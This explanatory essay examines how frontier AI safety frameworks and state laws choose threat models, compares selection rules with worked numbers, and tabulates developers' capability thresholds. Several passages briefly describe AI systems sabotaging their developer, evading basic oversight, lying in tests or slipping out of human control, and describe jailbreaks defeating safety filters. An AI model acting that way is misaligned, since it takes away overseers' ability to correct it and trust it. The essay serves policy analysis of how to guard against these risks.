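# The threat models behind frontier AI safety frameworks and laws

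## How a safety rule comes to depend on a scenario

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Since 2023, their developers, and later several governments, have written rules to prevent these models from causing a catastrophe. Under a typical rule, a developer tests each new model for certain dangerous abilities and strengthens its safeguards if it finds them. Nobody can test a model for everything that might go wrong, so the people who write the rule start from a few imagined disasters, such as an amateur building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help or a model escaping its developer's control. The disasters they choose determine, among other things, which companies the rule binds and what those companies have to look for.

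Specialists call such an imagined disaster a threat model, which is a specific account of how an AI system could lead to harm: who or what acts, what steps they take, what they target, and what damage results. ("Model" here means a description, not an AI model.) METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes threat models as plausible pathways from a frontier system to catastrophic harm. "AI could help terrorists" is too vague to be a threat model because it doesn't specify which terrorists, what help they get, or what happens as a result.

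### One scenario, taken apart

Biological weapons appear in most of the policies that METR surveyed. The best-known version of the scenario is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current safety policy of the company that makes the Claude models. In it, a person with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, wants to cause mass casualties, alone or in a small group, but does not know how. An AI model supplies the missing expertise, which allows the person or group to obtain a pathogen, produce enough of it and release it among a population, killing a great many people.

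Each part of the scenario rests on an assumption. The graduate matters only if such people exist and lack of knowledge is what has held them back. If the obstacle is laboratory skill, a model that only answers questions well would change little. The model's contribution also has to be measured against a baseline. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, counts only help that goes significantly beyond other available resources. By this standard, a model that repeats a textbook adds no danger, even if its answers look alarming.

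Small changes to the scenario call for different precautions. If a well-funded team with recent doctorates replaces the graduate, the attackers lack the knowledge of a few hundred leading specialists rather than general laboratory guidance. Anthropic has a separate threshold for a model that could stand in for one of those specialists. If the AI system itself does the damage, without a human attacker, screening outside users' questions hardly helps, and the developer has to monitor what the system does inside the company.

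### From voluntary policies to law

A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. It sets out the developer's threat models, or at least the precautions that follow from them. Companies use various names for it, including "responsible scaling policy", "preparedness framework" and "frontier safety framework". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) hold that a complete framework would have four components. It would identify risks, analyse them against a stated limit, specify what the company will do to reduce them, and state who inside the company decides and who checks.

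METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example that September. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) later summed up the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic described capability levels in advance, paired each with safeguards, and promised to pause if a model reached a level before its safeguards were ready.

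Governments took up the form in May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies agreed there to publish their own frameworks before the next summit, in France. According to AGORA's archive copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. The last two requirements are close to a request for threat models and the reasons behind them. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* singled out only one danger in its headline points, help with biological and chemical weapons.

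Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six of the sixteen original signatories are not on that list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, while Cohere and NVIDIA gave more weight to risks in particular domains of use than to catastrophe alone.

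California made the voluntary practice mandatory in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In the act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature called frameworks an industry best practice and complained that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. New York's governor signed a comparable law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The state then rewrote it to match California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amended version takes effect in January 2027. Illinois became the third state to pass such a law in 2026, and its developers must have frameworks from January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes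 that only the Illinois law requires a yearly independent audit. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework.

Anthropic's policy, the first of these frameworks, became looser in one respect while the law was becoming stricter. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its implied promise to pause on its own if it could not keep risks acceptable, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company argued that pausing alone would give less careful developers the lead. It now separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic also declines to adopt any statute's definition of "catastrophic risk" in the policy and deals with legal requirements in separate documents. A single developer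 may therefore work with both its own scenarios and a separate set chosen by a legislature.

### Where the scenario enters

A scenario can shape four parts of a rule: who it covers, which harms count, what must be tested, and what triggers safeguards.

Coverage also depends on an assumption about where a catastrophe would start, though it looks like the most neutral of these because lawmakers usually define it with numbers. SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California legislature wrote that it wanted warning of serious dangers from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It conceded in the same findings that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future. If the graduate in the worked example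 got equally good help from a model below the computing threshold, the harm would be no smaller, but the act would have imposed no duties on that model's developer.

The scenario behind a rule is most visible in the rule's definition of harm. AGORA's text of the act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and only if the model contributes in one of several listed ways. The list includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, so the graduate's attack qualifies, but the same number of deaths caused in an unlisted way would not.

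Tests also depend on the scenario. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the usual sequence, in which a developer picks a broad domain, such as biological weapons, works with experts to write detailed scenarios within it, and then bases the tests on those scenarios. Suppose the experts believe that novices are stopped by a lack of bench skills. The developer can run a "bottleneck" assessment, which checks whether the model enables novices to carry out laboratory protocols. If it does not, the developer can treat the risk as low, but that conclusion may be wrong if the experts misidentified the obstacle. A more expensive method, threat simulation, depends less on their judgment about the obstacle. Novices work through a simulated version of a core sequence of the attack, some with the model and some without, and the developer compares their success rates.

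Both methods still begin with an attack that somebody thought of. General tests can partly make up for this. The Frontier Model Forum points out that broad benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning can detect jumps in ability that specialised tests miss. But such a jump shows only that something has changed, and somebody must still work out what harm it makes possible.

Safeguards come last in the sequence. Most frameworks tie them to a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger protection. Google DeepMind derives thresholds directly from scenarios. In the method METR quotes, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. The scenario also shapes the safeguards. For models that could help the graduate, Anthropic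 maintains filters that screen for dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security controls. These measures are suited to stopping an outsider, who would have to get help through the company's product or steal the model. For a model that might itself sabotage the company's work, Anthropic instead plans to use monitoring and publish reports on how its systems behave.

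In the American state laws, legislators decide who is covered and which harm counts, and they largely leave the tests and thresholds to the developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this division because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, provided that public bodies can check their claims. Under this arrangement, developers may never test for a scenario that the statute omits, and they decide what form the scenarios it includes will take in testing.

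### Capability, computation and tolerance

Three kinds of limit appear in these rules, and writers on the subject sometimes call all of them "thresholds". They measure different things.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training above which a law treats a model as covered. California's threshold is 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 operations has the "high impact" capabilities that bring extra duties, and the Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact (European Commission, *Article 51*). Such a threshold is practical because a developer can estimate training computation without testing what the model can do, but it doesn't measure the model's abilities in biology or hacking. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore treats computation as a first filter for finding models of possible concern,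 and as unsuitable for judging whether a risk is acceptable. The threshold also becomes outdated, because better data, improved training methods and new designs can all raise a model's abilities without more computation, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes. The European Commission's *Recital 111* provides for adjusting the EU figure for that reason.

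A capability threshold is more closely tied to the danger because it describes something a model can do, but it does not specify how likely a disaster is. A risk tolerance addresses likelihood by setting the greatest probability and severity of harm that a developer or regulator will accept.

Some invented figures show how the two connect. Suppose a developer will let its model add at most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than a thousand people. Suppose also that ten untrained people attempt such an attack each year, and that each would succeed 1 time in 10,000 without the model. While the odds are this small, the added risk is roughly

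*n* × (*p₁* − *p₀*),

where *n* is the number of attempts, *p₀* the chance of success without the model and *p₁* the chance with it. With ten attempts, the developer reaches its limit when the model lifts each attacker's odds from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. With a hundred attempts it reaches the limit at 1.1 in 10,000. The tolerance is the same in both cases, but the second calls for a far stricter capability threshold, solely because the scenario contains more attackers.

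No one has good figures for *n* or for either probability, which partly explains why developers prefer to write capability thresholds directly. The Frontier Model Forum says capability thresholds are easier to measure than risk and track it better than computation does, but are a less direct measure of risk itself. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, every developer fell below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and many relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Without a stated tolerance, an outsider cannot tell from a threshold how much risk the developer meant to allow, so the scenario is the only justification for the threshold.

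The same study gave most developers scores near zero for commitments to look for risks they had not already identified. Their frameworks mostly covered predefined categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. A developer with no procedure for finding new scenarios depends heavily on having picked the right ones at the start. Why did developers and lawmakers choose these scenarios, and what do the scenarios miss?

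## Rules for choosing which scenarios to cover

At least five rules could determine which scenarios a safety framework or an AI law covers, and they can produce quite different lists.

The vocabulary for these rules comes from the study of nuclear accidents. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) said a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They described each scenario by a triplet of description, probability and damage, and defined risk as the whole set of triplets. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds the same pairing of likelihood and severity in today's safety standards, but describes AI risk modelling as nascent compared with practice in other safety-critical industries.

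Choosing what a rule should cover takes one more quantity, because some dangers respond to rules better than others. For each scenario, let

- *p* be the probability that it happens within some period, say ten years, if no rule covers it;
- *L* be the loss if it happens, in some common unit;
- *r* be the share of that loss, on average, that the rule would prevent, from 0 to 1.

### Five rules

Most-probable selection means covering the scenarios with the highest *p* among those bad enough to be candidates, regardless of how much damage each would do.

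Ranking by expected loss selects the scenarios with the highest *p* × *L*, the probability times the damage, so a 1-in-100 chance of losing 10,000 counts as a loss of 100. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common definition of risk as probability times consequence because the product hides a difference that people care about. A 3-in-10 chance of losing 10 and a 3-in-10,000 chance of losing 10,000 both come to 3, yet a country might easily absorb a loss of 10 and never recover from a loss of 10,000. They preferred to keep the whole curve, which gives the chance of each level of damage or worse.

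Credence-weighted selection (a credence is a degree of belief) picks the scenarios with the highest *p* × *L* × *r*, which is the loss that a rule would prevent on average. An enormous danger scores zero if no rule could reduce it, so a smaller one that a simple test would nearly eliminate would rank higher. If some scenarios cost more to cover than others, the regulator also has to weigh the cost against the loss prevented.

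Worst-case selection means covering the scenarios with the highest *L*, however unlikely, usually on condition that they are at least realistic. It resembles the maximin rule in decision theory, which selects the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Under strict maximin, a precaution that only makes the worst outcome less likely has no value, because that outcome is still possible and just as bad. Someone who values the precaution for lowering the odds is using probabilities, if only roughly.

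An eligibility filter works differently from all of these rankings. The authors state several conditions and cover a scenario only if it meets every one. If *c₁*, *c₂* and so on each equal 1 when a scenario meets a condition and 0 when it does not, the test is

*c₁* × *c₂* × … × *cₘ* = 1.

A filter excludes any scenario that fails even one condition, however much damage the scenario is expected to cause. OpenAI and Meta both state conditions of this kind, which Stelling and colleagues list as plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A filter also doesn't limit how many scenarios can pass.

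### Four scenarios, two places

Suppose a rule can cover only two of the four scenarios below, and each costs the same to cover. All the numbers and yes-or-no entries are invented. "Loss of control" means that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it. "Slow erosion" means that courts, elections and the press gradually stop working as people hand decisions over to AI systems.

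| Scenario | *p* | *L* | *r* | *p* × *L* | *p* × *L* × *r* | Sudden? | Measurable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cyberattack | 0.30 | 10 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | yes | yes |
| Biological attack by a novice | 0.03 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 30 | 18 | yes | yes |
| Loss of control | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | yes | no |
| Slow erosion of institutions | 0.15 | 300 | 0.05 | 45 | 2.25 | no | no |

The low *r* for loss of control has some basis in the field's current state. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve published frameworks a median score of 6% for their measures against loss of control, though the score reflects what the documents contain, not how well the measures work.

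Here are the pairs that each rule leads to, with the loss that covering each pair would prevent on average:

| Rule | Scenarios covered | Average loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable | cyberattack, slow erosion | 3.75 |
| Expected loss | loss of control, slow erosion | 12.25 |
| Credence-weighted | biological attack, loss of control | 28 |
| Worst case | loss of control, biological attack | 28 |
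| Filter: sudden and measurable | cyberattack, biological attack | 19.5 |

Credence weighting scores highest because it is designed to maximise the last column. Surprisingly, the filter does better than ranking by expected loss, which gives a place to slow erosion, a large danger of which this rule would prevent only a twentieth. The filter favours scenarios where precautions work, perhaps partly because a developer can often do something about a danger it can measure. But the filter would exclude loss of control even if *L* were a million.

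### Two meanings of "most probable"

People who argue about the most probable AI catastrophe may be asking different questions. One is which scenario is most likely to happen (the highest P(*s*)). The other is which scenario is most likely to have led to a catastrophe, if one happens (the highest P(*s* | *C*), where *C* is a catastrophe of some stated size).

If every scenario on the list counts as a catastrophe, both questions have the same answer, because conditioning on *C* divides every probability by the same number. The answers can differ when the definition sets a minimum loss. If the minimum is 1,000 and the losses in the example are treated as exact, only the biological attack and loss of control qualify, with a combined chance of about 0.04. Given a catastrophe, the chance that it came from a novice's biological attack is then three in four, and the chance that it came from loss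 of control is one in four. The cyberattack is ten times as likely to happen as the biological attack, but it can't be the route to a catastrophe because its loss is below the minimum.

Two people can agree on every estimate even if one calls a cyberattack the most probable scenario and the other calls a biological attack the most probable catastrophe. A legislature that sets a minimum number of deaths is asking what could cause harm on that scale rather than what will happen.

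### How far the picks depend on the numbers

If the probability of loss of control is 0.002 instead of 0.01 and nothing else changes, its expected loss falls from 100 to 20, below both the biological attack and slow erosion. The loss that the rule would prevent falls from 10 to 2, just under the 2.25 for slow erosion. Expected loss and credence weighting now both select the biological attack and slow erosion, while worst-case selection still picks the same pair as before. Credence weighting and worst-case selection therefore agreed earlier only because of the probability chosen for loss of control.

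A fivefold change is realistic, as forecasts of biological risk show. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected that ability only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025.

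The same forecasts give a rough estimate of *r*. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's restrictions) and the law made suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. The measures would thus remove about two-thirds of the total risk, and about nine-tenths of the part that AI had added. AI rules would account for only part of this reduction, because the screening is done by other companies.

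*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, extends the calculation to expected loss. Its author imagined that AI enabled an additional 10% of science undergraduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and that it also did well in a study of the other steps of an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The author equated this increase with about 10,000 additional expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage, which implies that the average epidemic would kill roughly two million people.

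All the forecasts behind that estimate carried high uncertainty. Such figures summarise expert judgment because there is no record of past AI-assisted epidemics. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* accepts that expert judgment may be necessary where historical data are sparse, but notes that researchers have hardly explored how to use such judgments properly for frontier AI.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

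Some economists and philosophers object to this approach because, they argue, there are no probabilities to multiply. They cite Knightian uncertainty, named after Frank Knight, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot say how likely each one is. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, counts artificial intelligence as a possible case and asks what basis anyone could have for choosing between 10% and 60% as the chance that AI causes horrific harm within 50 years.

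The standard defence of worst-case rules starts with the philosopher John Rawls. He thought that maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst outcome, made sense for a person who cannot rely on any probabilities, cares little for gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and finds the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions. In an example that Sunstein quotes, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Trying for the extra $50 seems foolhardy when the odds are unknown. Gardiner limits the principle to realistic threats, since otherwise any imagined catastrophe could justify any precaution. The philosopher Hopster finds that scholars on all sides accept this limit, and proposes using the precautionary principle where cost–benefit analysis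 fails to give an answer.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two attitudes that can lead to the same caution. Ambiguity aversion means deciding as if the odds were unfavourable because nobody can state them precisely. Risk avoidance means giving worse outcomes extra weight because they are worse. Better forecasts would weaken the argument from ambiguity but not the argument from risk avoidance. A legislature that singles out mass-death scenarios because it gives mass death extra weight therefore need not drop them when someone produces a good estimate of their probability.

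Economists replied to Rawls that maximin is far too cautious. Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that it leads to absurd decisions, such as giving up a near-certainty of great wealth for a probably miserable life because the first option carries a one-in-a-million chance of ruin. Sunstein thinks this sort of objection fails because it relies on known odds, while the rule's defenders have in mind cases without them.

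The more serious problem is how much a society would have to give up. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also eliminate large gains in health, safety and wealth, so the condition that people care little about such gains rarely holds. A society facing ten or a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability could also spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for less severe but still terrible events with a 90% chance of happening.

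Complete ignorance is also rare. Regulators can often give a range for the probability, and that may be enough to choose a scenario. In the worked example, covering loss of control prevents an average loss of 1,000 × *p*, compared with 2.25 for slow erosion, so it deserves the second place whenever *p* is above 0.225%. A regulator who knew only that *p* was between 0.5% and 5% would therefore choose loss of control. A range of 0.01% to 5% includes values on both sides of the threshold, so the regulator might reasonably use worst-case reasoning to decide.

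Sunstein takes a middle position, in which a prudent regulator should ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much society gives up by guarding against it. Regulators may be able to answer both questions roughly even when they can't estimate the probabilities. By this standard, a law requiring companies to run tests and publish reports is much easier to defend on worst-case grounds than a ban on a technology, because society gives up less if the feared event was never going to happen.

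### Why the list alone does not identify the rule

In the worked example, credence weighting, worst-case selection, and choosing the most likely routes to a loss of 1,000 or more all selected biological attack and loss of control. A filter for sudden and potentially enormous harms would select them too. A reader who sees only the finished list therefore cannot tell which rule its authors used, or whether they copied an older list without using any rule. If biological weapons are on the list, the reader cannot infer that its authors think such an attack is the most probable danger, or that they weighed anything.

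All four scenarios could happen, or none, so their probabilities don't have to add up to 1. If the four in the example are independent, there is a 57% chance that none of them occurs. Kaplan and Garrick required the categories in a risk analysis to be mutually exclusive so that analysts would not enter the same event twice. Their rule still allows for a cyberattack this year and an epidemic next year.

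Scenarios compete for money and staff, so dropping loss of control is justified only if the effort would prevent more harm elsewhere. Showing that a cyberattack is more likely than loss of control is not enough to establish that.

Scoring scenarios one at a time can also mislead, because precautions can succeed or fail together. *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) showed that working down a priority list can miss the best set of precautions when their effects are uncertain and correlated. Suppose a company relies on the same filter on users' questions to stop both biological and cyber attacks. One good jailbreak could defeat both protections. A regulator who especially wants to avoid very large losses might do better to pair one of these protections with a lower-scoring precaution that would fail for different reasons.

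In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that risk avoidance and ambiguity aversion can each give donors good reason to divide their money among several charities. A mixed list of scenarios might also come from the same wish to diversify.

### What each rule would leave in a document

The evidence for a rule has to come from the text around the list and from the way the list changes over time.

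The clearest sign of which rule a document uses is the probabilities it gives. Selecting the most probable scenarios requires estimates of *p*, or at least a ranking by likelihood. Ranking by expected loss also requires estimates of damage. Credence weighting requires a further estimate of the risk with and without the safeguard, like the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% in the biosecurity forecasts. Describing a risk with adjectives is not enough for these rules. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell distinguishes a quantitative analysis, which computes the probabilities and consequences of failures, from a qualitative one, which may conclude only that a risk is "small".

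Stelling and colleagues think developers should concentrate on the scenarios where severity multiplied by probability is highest, which amounts to ranking them by expected loss. They also think developers should publish the severity and probability scores, including those for scenarios they decided not to prioritise. None of the twelve companies publishes such scores. Some may have private estimates, but an outsider cannot confirm from the frameworks that any of them ranked its scenarios this way.

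A stated risk tolerance is weaker evidence of the same kind. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year. To apply such a limit, a company has to estimate both likelihood and damage. A pure worst-case rule would not need the 1% figure. It would focus on the scale of the harm, and its only requirement about likelihood would be that the threat is realistic.

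An eligibility filter usually appears as a set of conditions joined by "and". Some conditions may look like weighing, since "plausible" is a crude version of *p* and "severe" a crude version of *L*, but each is pass or fail. A clearer sign of filtering is that a document excludes a scenario for failing one condition, without comparing its expected damage with that of the scenarios it includes.

A catch-all category suggests that the drafters of a list knew they might have missed some scenarios. Critics of a well-known study of reactor accidents complained that its list of scenarios could never be complete. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a category called "other" for everything nobody had thought of, and said that analysts should give it a probability too, starting from the evidence that no such event had yet occurred. A residual clause in a law can serve a similar purpose. If the clause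 extends the list to harms of comparable gravity, severity is at least part of the basis for the list. Drafters who select the most probable scenarios have little reason to include such a clause. If the rule is instead a filter that requires every harm to meet all the stated conditions, a clause admitting harms that fail one of them would defeat it.

Revision may be the hardest sign of credence weighting to fake. Under this rule, a new finding about likelihood should move a scenario up or down even if nothing else has changed. Forecasters revise their estimates in this way. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results of a randomised trial of AI help with laboratory work. They also expected that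 likelihood to double if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement in performance.

That sort of news would not change a list made with a filter, but a new test for a harm that nobody could measure before, for example, would. A worst-case list would change if a worse scenario turned up or an existing one proved impossible. It is harder for a company to produce a history of scenarios being added and removed as the evidence changed than to add a paragraph about probabilities to its policy.

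## What scenarios the developers' capability thresholds describe

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that automates AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic does not. Only Google DeepMind has one for manipulation. Each company deals differently with an AI system that works against its own developer.

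Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind follows, dates from April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) explains its compliance with newer laws in a separate document.

OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards during development. Google has "critical capability levels" for severe harm and, since April 2026, lower "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. Anthropic lists four thresholds.

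The companies also mean different things by "catastrophe". OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Neither Anthropic nor Google gives a figure, though Anthropic offers existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples.

The table below breaks the thresholds into the parts of a threat model. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and "uplift" is the extra ability an attacker gets from the model. The table omits automated research because it does not fit these columns.

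| Threshold | Who acts | What the model contributes | Obstacle removed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training | Help making or obtaining weapons and using them | Lack of expertise (implied) | Catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-funded team with recent PhDs | The work of a world-leading specialist | Scarcity of specialists | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
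| OpenAI, biology, High | Novices | Help making known agents | Laboratory skill | More frequent terrorist attacks |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Experts, or the model with laboratory tools | A new agent, or the whole production process | Ideas, design and human labour | Millions of deaths |
| Google, CBRN | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in reference scenarios | Not stated | Severe, no figure |
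| OpenAI, cyber, High | Attackers of any kind, or the model | Automated attacks or discovery of flaws | Limits on scale | Advantage shifts to attackers |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | A lone attacker, or the model | New attacks on well-defended systems | Scarcity of unknown flaws | Military or industrial systems hacked |
| Google, cyber | Not stated | Uplift in high-impact attacks | Not stated | Severe, no figure |
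| Google, manipulation | People misusing the model | Power to change beliefs and behaviour | Not stated | Severe, no figure |
| Anthropic, misaligned systems | The AI system | Sabotage | Lack of access and autonomy | Higher odds of a later catastrophe |
| Google, stealth | The AI system | Evasion of basic oversight | Lack of awareness and stealth | Human control undermined |

Other large developers address many of the same risks. In their 2025 frameworks, Amazon set thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, while Microsoft covered the first two and "advanced autonomy". Meta's 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI divided its risks into malicious use and loss of control. For loss of control, it limited how often a model could lie in a test, which measures a tendency rather than a capability.

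### Biological and chemical weapons

All three leading companies start with an attacker who has limited training or means, but they measure the model's contribution against different baselines. OpenAI asks whether a novice gets meaningful help beyond unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. Anthropic's baseline, in its threshold for novel weapons, is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If the baselines weren't fixed, each new model would seem to add less danger as competitors released equally helpful ones.

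Competitors' models can still affect the decision later. When Google judges whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether an equally capable public model has weaker protections, since its own release would then add little risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, it must announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise.

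To test for the novice scenario, a developer has to decide what stops novices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September, gives laboratory skill as one of the main obstacles, especially the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of troubleshooting and compared its scores with thresholds based on how human experts did:

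| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Errors in published procedures | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 48% | 63% | 36% |

OpenAI counted Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests and, as a precaution, treated it as High. One of those three results depends on OpenAI's adjustment for refusals, which it makes because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may be able to answer some of them. All four tests check whether the model can diagnose a failed experiment, but not whether a novice could act on the diagnosis. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory trials might change its conclusion.

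Anthropic's upper threshold concerns a well-funded team that lacks only a leading specialist. A model crosses it if it can replace that specialist from designing the weapon to releasing it. Anthropic considers only weapons that could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse, so a new poison capable of killing a few hundred people would not count, even if the model had done all the expert work. In March 2025 the equivalent threshold covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic revised the current threshold in May 2026 to match the feared scenario more closely.

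A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in two ways. It can enable an expert to develop a new threat comparable to the agents in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's most dangerous class, which spread easily and kill a high share of the people they infect. Or it can use connected tools and equipment to complete the whole engineering or synthesis process for a new agent or a known, regulated one without human intervention.

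Astra scored below OpenAI's provisional thresholds on all four current tests for the Critical level. In one, the model had to predict how well three newly studied bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of various mammals. It scored at most 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts on the thresholds for three of the tests and says that setting them is difficult. All four tests concern biological design, so they provide little evidence about the second route, because a model could automate the production of a known pathogen without designing anything. OpenAI lists laboratory automation as one of the obstacles.

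OpenAI has written three detailed scenarios for the High level, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and is developing four for the Critical level. It shares them with selected outsiders but does not publish them, because they might help an attacker. Google does not describe its "reference scenarios" in its framework either. This secrecy is reasonable, but it means readers cannot check whether the companies have identified the right obstacles.

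The attacker a company has in mind also affects how well it guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Google recommends only moderately high security at its CBRN threshold because the attackers it considers are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal the weights. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard it applied to the novice scenario. It reasoned that the scenario requires many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that works on nearly any question is more likely to give them that access than a theft. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry prepare for much stronger attackers.

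### Why nuclear weapons get less testing

In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its "research categories", which cover abilities it studies but does not test against High and Critical levels. Basic facts about nuclear weapons are public, but building a working one requires extensive, classified expertise, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse questions about building such weapons, and plans to work with US security officials to assess the risk.

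OpenAI demoted the category even though its analysis suggests that nuclear risks are likely to be of substantially greater severity, and it promises to prioritize research on them. Chemical weapons get less attention because OpenAI considers them potentially less severe than biological ones. It therefore concentrates on biological tests and uses the results to set the level for both.

Google covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons with a single threshold. Anthropic names only chemical and biological weapons in its current table, although its 2025 thresholds referred to CBRN weapons generally.

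### Cyberattacks and the Astra decision

OpenAI considers a model High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. It could do this by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The danger comes from the number of attacks, which may be of a familiar kind.

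A model is Critical if it can find and exploit "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's makers, in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new type of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Google's threshold applies to a model that helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. This is harder to test because evaluators have to forecast the additional harm, whereas they can watch a model break into a browser.

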